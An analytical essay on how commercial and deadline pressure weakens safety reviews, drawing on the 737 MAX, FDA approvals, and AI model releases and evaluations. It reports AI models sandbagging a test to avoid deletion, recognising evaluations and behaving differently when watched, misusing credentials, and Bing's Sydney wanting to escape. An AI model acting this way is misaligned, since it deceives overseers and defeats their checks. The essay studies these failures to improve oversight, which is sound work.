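The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight and landed safely. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, worked out the problem and told the crew to use the switches. The remedy worked, but two pilots surrounded by alarms could not be relied on to think of it in time.

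Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated activation, and had concluded from their collective experience that crews could manage with well-understood techniques. This is a reasonable description of what happened in June 2016. The problem is that the experts relied on their own judgement about pilots when the company had a test result that was evidence against it.

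That result appeared in at least six versions of an internal Boeing document on MCAS between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives prepared, approved or received them. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents.

The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, was one of the two managers who approved the 2016 change. He told investigators that he had not known about the ten-second result, the reliance on one sensor, or the possibility of repeated activation. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him directly. On this claim, at least, the review failed because people with the standing and evidence to challenge it let it through.

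### The A320neo and the simulator

Boeing did not originally want to build the MAX. Its European rival Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising that its new engines would use up to 15% less fuel. The following month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft, because the business case for putting new engines on the 737 was weak.

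In the spring of 2011, the head of American Airlines warned Boeing that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, according to a *New York Times* account cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. By August, Boeing had launched the re-engined 737. One analyst put the cost of re-engining at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

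Competition therefore affected safety before any review began. A new aircraft could have had room for large engines and might not have needed MCAS. By the time reviewers saw the software, the company had already promised customers the design that required it.

Boeing also promised that pilots who flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX without training in a simulator. This mattered to airlines because simulator training would take pilots off their normal work. Under a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

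The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken roughly 7% to 8% of the profit on a Southwest aircraft, an unwelcome but manageable loss. By early 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. People who understood the risk would not have accepted it to save $400 million, which suggests that those involved didn't believe it was real.

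Boeing's training goal gave its staff a reason not to look very hard at how long pilots would need to deal with an MCAS failure. If Boeing had told the FAA that some pilots might need more than ten seconds, the natural response would have been to train pilots for it in a simulator. The claim about reaction time and the promise to customers that pilots would not need simulator training depended on each other. Boeing had recognised early on that MCAS put this promise at risk, so in 2013 it decided to play down the system's novelty.

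The same goal influenced other decisions. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup airspeed indicator because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing had also cut 2,000 hours from one set of tests of the aircraft's electronics in 2012 to save money. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and after the first flight in 2016 Boeing gave Teal, who approved key design decisions, restricted stock options as thanks for keeping to the schedule. There is no evidence that this personal reward for speed changed any particular decision.

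### The staff survey and the investigation's findings

In November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing reported the results of a survey of its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it.

These figures are worrying because the staff were supposed to act for a regulator. But the survey measured what staff felt, and someone can feel pressure and still refuse to sign. It also has no figure from a time when competition was weaker, so it can't show that competition with Airbus made the pressure worse. The 29% may matter more than the 39%, because a company won't find out how much pressure there is if staff expect to be punished for reporting it.

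The House investigators attributed the crashes to production pressure, faulty assumptions about MCAS and pilots, Boeing's concealment of information, the conflict of interest in delegated certification, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the investigators replied that, if it had, the rules were inadequate.

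After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff carried out the agency's first detailed analysis of MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software. Their February 2019 draft identified questionable assumptions but no breach of the regulations and nothing that required corrective action. The second crash came a month later. An international group of regulators looked for research behind the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times and found none.

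FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, overruling them on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for Boeing's 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service thought that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Moving every decision from Boeing to the FAA would therefore not have removed commercial pressure from the review.

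### Delegated certification since the crashes

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at large aircraft manufacturers. In response to the four-second claim, Congress also barred the FAA from delegating the safety assessment of a critical system until the agency has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

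The same law created an expert panel on safety at Boeing and similar companies. In February 2024, the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its certification unit, and the panel thought this gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the unit's members or retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions about salaries and whom to lay off first. Boeing responded that it had taken important steps but had more work to do.

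In 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September, it let the company resume some of the final safety checks on individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft leaving the factory, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing the airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken that work back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

Delegation has survived mostly because nobody has found a practical way to do without it. AI companies' reviewers are in a similar position, except that they usually aren't acting on behalf of a regulator. The panel's most relevant finding for them is that even after two crashes, a new law and a reorganisation, a Boeing employee who said no could still have reason to worry about their pay.

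### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The FDA's reviewers are civil servants, and their salaries do not depend on whether a drug sells. But since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the agency has promised to work faster. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that in 2008 the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

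No law required the FDA to meet these deadlines, although people often call them legal deadlines. It still had strong reasons to meet them. In 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, and Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years.

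In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the deadlines affected drug safety. They found that once the deadlines took effect, FDA approvals of drugs containing new active ingredients clustered in the weeks before the deadline. They then counted the safety problems that emerged after drugs went on sale, comparing drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at any other time.

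| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn from sale for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Given a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| At least one form of the drug discontinued by its maker | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

With an odds ratio of 5.5, if 2% of the comparison drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of the drugs approved just before the deadline would be. The intervals are wide because the FDA and manufacturers rarely withdraw drugs, so the true effect on withdrawals could be very large or quite modest.

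The FDA disputed the result, and its economist Clark Nardinelli set out the objections in a letter. In July 2008 Carpenter published a corrected analysis, which still found a link between late approvals and safety problems. The figures in the table come from the original paper, so they show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

The deadline was for a decision, so a reviewer could have met it by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence. One plausible reason a shortage of time would lead to approvals instead is that a refusal needs a justification that will stand up to the company's objections, and a reviewer with a vague worry has no time left to develop one. Pentagon officials who doubted a cost estimate were in much the same position.

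### Whether the deadline caused the problems

An alternative explanation is that some drugs are harder to evaluate. Reviewers take longer when the evidence for a drug is borderline, so such a drug is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches. It may also cause more harm than other drugs, however carefully reviewers examine it.

This objection is serious but incomplete. If difficulty explained everything, the drugs that reviewers kept past the deadline should also have had a poor safety record, since they were presumably among the hardest. But the comparison group included both those drugs and drugs approved early, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

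Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a larger dataset and again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that these approvals had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation, when reviewers would normally resolve remaining doubts. Carpenter led both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

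Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged the 2012 analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli and Lanthier had also written to the journal on the FDA's behalf in 2008. They had an interest in defending the agency, but they knew its records better than most outsiders. After two rounds of dispute, the link between the FDA's formal deadlines and safety is best treated as likely but contested.

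*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) provides better evidence that time pressure matters, without relying on those deadlines. It found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. No formal quota or incentive explained the surges. Drugs approved at those times were associated with more reports of serious harm, including deaths. The researchers attribute this to officials wanting to finish pending work before a break and reviewing less strictly when they do.

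Difficult drugs are a less plausible explanation for this pattern, because an approaching holiday does not make a drug more dangerous. Companies might time their applications in a way that produces some of the pattern, though, and reports of side effects are a rough measure of harm. If the result is right, reviewers can rush to finish before a date even when nobody has set it as a deadline.

The studies don't show that the FDA should have abandoned its targets. Patients also die while waiting for good drugs, and the studies counted the harm from drugs approved too soon but not the benefit of getting other drugs sooner. An AI company can make a similar argument for launching a useful model quickly, though the argument is weaker when customers already have a slightly older model that does most of the same things.

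### Rivalry without the rush, and the rush without rivalry

The timing of Boeing's mistakes points to commercial interest rather than a last-minute rush. The slow simulator test took place more than four years before the FAA certified the MAX, and Boeing decided to play down MCAS only seven months after the test. Boeing had ample time to test more pilots but no reason to want the answer, because a bad result would have threatened its promise to airlines.

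FDA drug reviewers had no product to sell and no competitor to beat, yet they seem to have made worse decisions when time was short. This suggests that independence from the company does not protect reviewers from the effects of deadlines.

Neither case proves that competition alone makes a review fail. The MAX is a single aircraft, and investigators studied it closely because it crashed. Competition from the same rival did not stop Boeing from fixing a badly designed fuel switch after a 2016 test flight, though some of its officials had been reluctant to deal with it. It also did not stop Boeing from suspending MAX flights over possibly defective engine parts in May 2017, days before the first delivery.

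Other causes also contributed. The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance, so a company with no rivals might have made it too. Accident investigators also found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight in the certification of the 787's batteries. The 787 faced commercial pressures, but not from the A320neo, which Airbus launched after Boeing had designed most of the 787.

The drug studies cover far more decisions, but they provide no direct evidence about competition, because the FDA has no competitors. The drugs they compare were also not randomly assigned to early or late approval. McNicol's Pentagon data remain the better evidence on competition, since they cover periods when programmes competed more and less intensely under similar reviews.

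Reviewers at an AI company usually face pressure both from deadlines and from an employer that controls their pay and promotion, and the two need different remedies. Protecting their pay and promotion would put them in roughly the position of the FDA's staff, who could still be rushed, as testers at AI companies sometimes have been. Giving them more time would help with that, but it would not remove the pressure from their employer, which Boeing's engineers faced even though they had four years.

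## How safety evidence can look better than the model is

Reviewers with plenty of time and nothing to fear from their employer can still approve an unrealistic claim, because the evidence may already be too favourable when it reaches them. Even if nobody lies, the release team's ordinary decisions about how many tests to run, which version to submit and when to stop looking for problems can each make the model look safer than it is.

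### Too few tests

Suppose testers give the imagined model 30 tasks that it cannot complete, to see whether it will claim to have completed them. It correctly reports failure on all 30, and the summary for the reviewers accurately states "no false reports found". But a model that made false reports on one task in ten would still have about a 4% chance of making none in 30 tasks (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). With 95% confidence, the testers can conclude only that the rate of false reports is below about 10%.

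A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all of 300 tests only about 5% of the time. If a model does pass all 300, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate limit. Confidence of 95% means that this method sets the limit too low no more than about one time in twenty.

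A limit of 1% may be far too high. If customers give the model 100,000 such tasks a day, it could still make up to 1,000 false reports. Testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble customers' work. If testers come up with ten tasks and write 30 versions of each, they have 300 results but perhaps not much more evidence than from ten. The results become less informative if engineers train the model to avoid a failure they found and then run the same 300 tests again, because the model may have learned to handle those tasks without becoming more honest in general.

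### Choosing the best of several versions

Companies often finish training with several versions of a model, and somebody has to pick one. Suppose there are five, each makes a false report 2% of the time, and testers give each one 100 tasks. Any one version has about a 13% chance of showing no failures (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times). The chance that at least one of the five shows none is much higher:

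*1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵ ≈ 51%*

So about half the time, the product team will have a version with no failures in 100 tests, and will naturally submit it. Every figure the reviewers see is correct, but the version is just as unreliable as the four the team rejected.

The standard calculation is also misleading when a version is chosen from five because it passed every test. For a single version, 100 tests without a failure imply a failure rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But if all five versions really failed 3% of the time, at least one would still pass all 100 tests about 22% of the time, so the limit would be too low that often instead of the intended 5%. Allowing for the choice between five versions raises the limit to about 4.5%.

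*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the general problem. When people estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best, they should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option can look best through merit, a lucky estimate or both.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of one. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best. Smith and Winkler's original figures overstated this decrease because of an error in their simulation.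 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives larger figures for the disappointment.

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment, as first published | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, people choose the best option nearly three times out of four and still overestimate it by about half the typical error. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, makes the related point that the mistake is taking the best-looking option's score at face value, not choosing that option. The post's author agrees with a reader that this is similar in structure to the "winner's curse", in which a contractor who wins with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

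Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". For failure rates, a simple version is:

*adjusted rate = (failures seen + failures expected from experience) ÷ (tests run + tests the experience is worth)*

If earlier versions failed 2% of the time, and the reviewers give that experience the same weight as 100 tests, it counts as two failures in 100 tests. The version that passed all 100 of its own tests then has an estimated failure rate of (0 + 2) ÷ (100 + 100), or 1%. The experience deserves more weight if versions from the same training run have nearly always had similar failure rates. If it is weighted as 400 tests, it counts as eight failures, and the estimate rises to 8 ÷ 500, or 1.6%.

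Choosing the right weight takes judgement, and a product team will probably argue for a low one. A cruder remedy is to test the chosen version again. In 100 new tests, a version that fails 2% of the time has an 87% chance of failing at least once. Reviewers can also ask for the results of all five versions. They would then see roughly ten failures in 500 tests, which would worry them much more than none in 100.

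### Meta's private versions of Llama 4

A well-documented case of this kind of selection involves user preference rather than safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score and ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions there shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release.

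Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the site. To see how much luck could affect scores, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, about 20 points either way for each. That is true, but that margin of error is also why a company that publishes only the higher score will tend to mislead people. LMArena calculated that testing 50 versions would raise the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new users voted.

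LMArena's estimate of the size of the effect is more believable than that of Singh and colleagues, whose paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena also objected that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. Votes collected after a model's release gradually correct a lucky score on Chatbot Arena, but a lucky safety result can go uncorrected if the company never repeats the tests that persuaded its reviewers.

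### Testing one version and releasing another

One of Meta's Llama 4 entries came second on Chatbot Arena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one. Users noticed that the public version gave plainer answers. When LMArena added the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post that Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces. A gap of 30 places is probably too large for luck to explain.

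Meta had included "experimental" in the entry's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it changed its rules (statement quoted in Willison, 2025).

In a safety review, a mismatch between the evidence and the model is more likely to come from the schedule. Engineers keep improving a model while testers work on it, so a favourable result from three weeks ago may not apply to the current version. Suppose customers trying an early copy complain that the model refuses too many harmless requests, and engineers make it more willing to help. The change might also make it more willing to help with harmful requests, but the review file would still contain the results from before the change.

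Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, acknowledge that longer testing can make this problem worse, because the model has more time to change. The obvious compromise is to run the slow tests early and repeat a smaller set on the exact version the company will release. Testers also need to know which version they have. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, handled this well in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It had access to several versions of that OpenAI model and reported results for the one it understood to represent the launch candidate.

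### Weak attempts to draw out dangerous abilities

A model may do badly on a hacking test because it cannot hack or because the testers did not bring out its full ability. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 20%. If the tester allows ten independent attempts per task, the model will succeed at least once on about 89% of the tasks, and a determined attacker can try more than ten times. Both scores are accurate, but a reviewer who sees only the first will think the model is much less dangerous.

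An AI team can lower a model's danger score by limiting its attempts, tools or time during testing, just as a Pentagon manager could lower a cost estimate through the costing method, the acquisition plan or the technical assumptions. The team may do this without noticing. Finding out everything a model can do takes skill and patience, and a product team has little reason to spend another two weeks trying to show that its model is dangerous.

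Outside testers have more reason to look hard for problems but often lack the time. Charnock and colleagues find that in one to three weeks, testers can often identify only obvious weaknesses. They must rely on existing tests and basic prompts, and usually cannot design new methods, build special tools for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most models. Testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to a researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's Astra.

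Computing power is also scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that outside testers often share one connection to the model and reach its usage limit before they can finish large tests. Harder tests also cost more. The head of one testing company told Axios that a realistic new hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

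Outside testers have little power to demand better terms because companies give them access voluntarily. METR, a non-profit that tests models, disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to keep good relations with AI companies, NPR reports. A company's own testers can start earlier and presumably have more computing power, but they face the same launch deadline.

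Charnock and colleagues expect more time to reduce false alarms too, because testers could repeat a surprising result before reporting it. More time would therefore not always make a model look worse. But when testers use too few attempts or poor tools, the error nearly always makes the model look safer than it is.

A model can also deliberately score below its ability. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test, with a hidden warning that doing well would lead to a model's deletion. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted a failing score. This shows that a low score does not prove low ability, even when testers give a model every tool it needs. The situation was artificial, though, and one such result does not show that models often do this.

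Reviewers can catch weak testing if they know how the testers worked, but people outside the company often don't have that information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked companies' published reports against a list of what a reader needs to judge a test. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

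### Thresholds set or read after the results

Suppose the imagined company requires stronger safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 60% of the questions on a biology test. The model answers 62 out of 100 correctly. The product team looks through the questions and finds six badly worded ones, all of which the model got right. Without them the score is 56 out of 94, or 59.6%, which is below the threshold.

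The six questions may be bad, and removing bad questions is good practice, but nobody would have looked for them if the model had scored 58%. A team that checks only unwelcome results will find errors only in one direction. It could avoid this by checking every question before running the test, or by promising to examine scores just below the threshold as closely as those just above it.

The team has even more freedom if it sets no threshold in advance, because it can wait for the results and then choose a reasonable-sounding comparison that favors the model. If the model makes false reports in 14% of tests, the team can point out that the previous model did so in 18%. If it does so in 20%, the team can point out that a rival's model is worse.

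OpenAI's practice of setting warning scores before testing should reduce this problem. But a company sometimes has a good reason to change a warning score after seeing the results. Axios reports that many leading models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the tests no longer measure their abilities properly. A team whose model exceeds the warning score can then truthfully argue that the score means little. If reviewers accept the argument, they need a harder test to replace the old one, because otherwise the company has removed a warning without learning anything more about the danger.

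### When finding nothing proves little

Someone who reads "we found no evidence that the model can help with a cyberattack" in a summary can easily remember it as "the model cannot help with a cyberattack". How much the first statement supports the second depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if the model had it.

Suppose reviewers start by thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has a serious flaw. If the tests would catch the flaw 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result should lower that chance to about 2%. If rushed tests would catch it only 30% of the time, the same clean result should lower the chance only to about 15%:

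*0.20 × 0.70 ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 0.15*

The summary would probably read the same whether the tests catch this kind of flaw 90% of the time or 30%. An approver should therefore ask how often the tests have caught such flaws when they were deliberately planted. If nobody has tried this, either figure is a guess, and the product team is likely to guess the higher one.

### Models that suspect a test

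A clean result is even harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mix of records from tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one random record of each kind, the best model would rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best within each of the three companies' model families that the paper compared.

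These figures measure only whether models can recognise a test when asked, but models often consider the possibility unprompted too. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of records from its main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

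Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. O'Brien reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research cited this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess whether Opus 4.6 behaved as intended.

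A favourable test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model may recognise that it is being tested. The model may behave well in general, or only when it thinks someone is checking. Running the same test another thousand times would reduce statistical uncertainty but would not show which explanation is correct.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this suspicion has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. In experiments described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a model behaved covertly more often when researchers removed remarks about being in a test from its written reasoning.

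It is unclear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behavior, and it does not always make the model look safer. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. But the researchers found no systematic influence on outcomes overall, and one model that suspected a test followed a dangerous instruction because it thought the testers wanted it to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about tests respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

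OpenAI researchers have tried to reduce the problem by using real conversations. They take an anonymised conversation between a user and an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed significantly, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Standard tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. For one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see how it behaved in real use, so they could not adjust the predictions to fit the results.

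### Tests that make a model look worse

Some safety tests push a model harder than most customers ever will. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave, and lets them change the task after each attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. The failure rate in these searches will usually be much higher than in ordinary use because the agents are, in effect, choosing the worst of many results, much as a product team might choose the best.

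Testers also study models without their usual protections. SecureBio tested both the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without refusals, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that the institute's researchers remove many of the restrictions in public models. A customer who encounters all the filters and refusals will find the released model less dangerous than those results suggest.

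Some thresholds are cautious, since a model can reach one of OpenAI's warning scores without being dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. More evidence does not always help the product team. For example, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks only after further tests.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on tasks, they are not pursuing a long-term goal. So tests can support reassuring conclusions even about models that sometimes cheat.

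Reviewers cannot assume that tests that overstate risk cancel out tests that understate it. A company might spend thousands of hours attacking the filters that stop people from using its model to build a weapon, but run only 30 tests of whether the model lies about its work. The attacks would probably make the model look more dangerous than it is, but reviewers would learn nothing from them about how often the model lies.

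## AI reviews that were skipped, hurried or overruled

According to former employees, leaked messages and sworn testimony, AI companies have launched products before their reviewers had seen the evidence, and approvers have overruled reviewers. In one case, the company published its own account. Most of the well-documented cases involve OpenAI. Its reviews may be worse than its rivals', but it has probably also had more lawsuits and more former employees willing to talk.

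### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most advanced models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India an early version of the then-unannounced GPT-4 without waiting for the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, and the users did not know they were using GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*.

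*Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (Al-Sibai) describes signs, noticed by users, that the chatbot was already misbehaving in India in November 2022. Microsoft launched the new Bing in the West in February 2023. Within days, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft then limited the length of conversations.

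A small trial is a sensible way to find this kind of problem, and the one in India seems to have found it. Microsoft still launched about ten weeks later, so either the complaints did not reach the people planning the launch or those people did not think they were serious.

The evidence that Microsoft skipped the approval is strong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the claim in the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, but later conceded that they had. Kokotajlo also said that the safety board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned of the tests, though this claim has less support. Nobody can know whether a review before the tests would have changed anything.

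OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes *The New Yorker*'s account, in which an employee took a director, McCauley, aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it.

The directors were missing other information too. In the winter of 2022 Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. A board of directors can reverse a chief executive's decision only if it knows what the reviewers decided. OpenAI's directors were relying on the chief executive to tell them, which is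 a poor arrangement because even a scrupulously honest chief executive can forget things when busy.

### What Altman told Murati about the lawyers

In May 2026, a federal jury in Oakland watched recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Murati described a separate incident involving a later model. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which relays a report by The Verge.

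At the time, Murati checked what Altman had told her with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, found that the two men's accounts did not match, and had the board review the model.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the stronger claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to a trial report in the Piedmont Exedra. If Murati was talking about the same model, her testimony contradicts the claim that it was released without a review. Molo also asked an expert on non-profit organisations to assume that his claim was true, and the expert replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. That opinion is reasonable, but it is not evidence of what Altman did because it rests on Molo's assumption.

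Altman's reported defence was general. When Molo asked whether he had misled people he worked with, Altman avoided a direct answer, The Mendocino Voice reports, then said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", which Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* also quotes. He may have misunderstood the lawyers. Murati could testify that the statement was wrong, but she had no direct way of knowing why he made it.

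Her evidence is still fairly good, because she gave it under oath about a conversation she took part in. She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some reason to damage OpenAI. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she also testified that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive when the board removed him in 2023, which someone with a grudge would probably have left out.

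This incident is separate from the test in India, though people sometimes confuse the two because both involved the same safety board and versions of GPT-4. Microsoft went ahead without approval in India, whereas the model in Murati's testimony went through review because she asked the lawyers a question. Other companies could copy this safeguard with almost no extra work by requiring whoever is said to have granted an exemption from review to confirm it in writing.

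### One week to test GPT-4o

Most launches reach the reviewers, but sometimes with very little time left. In the spring of 2024 OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-4o, its first big chance to apply the safety framework it had announced the previous year. Its leaders had set a launch date in May, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the safety tests began. Testers squeezed the checks for catastrophic risks into one week, despite complaints from employees, according to a *Washington Post* report that the Sun Journal reprinted.

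Three people told the newspaper about this anonymously, for fear of retaliation. One said the company had "basically failed at the process". Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the long-term safety of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products.

A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, said, however, that a week had been enough to finish the tests. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had arranged for human testers in several cities to be ready as soon as the model arrived. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders, including Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

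The fallback plan was a good idea because reviewers find it hard to refuse a launch when the only alternative is to cancel it, and this plan would have let OpenAI keep its date and its party while rejecting the newest version. But it depended on somebody noticing a problem in time. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that advises on releases, that it would have little time to analyse the results. Someone with one evening to read test results can spot an alarming score, but will probably not work out that a reassuring score came from a badly designed test.

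OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", acknowledged that the launch was stressful, and promised to allow more time in future. Even a witness favourable to the company said the team had agreed not to do it that way again.

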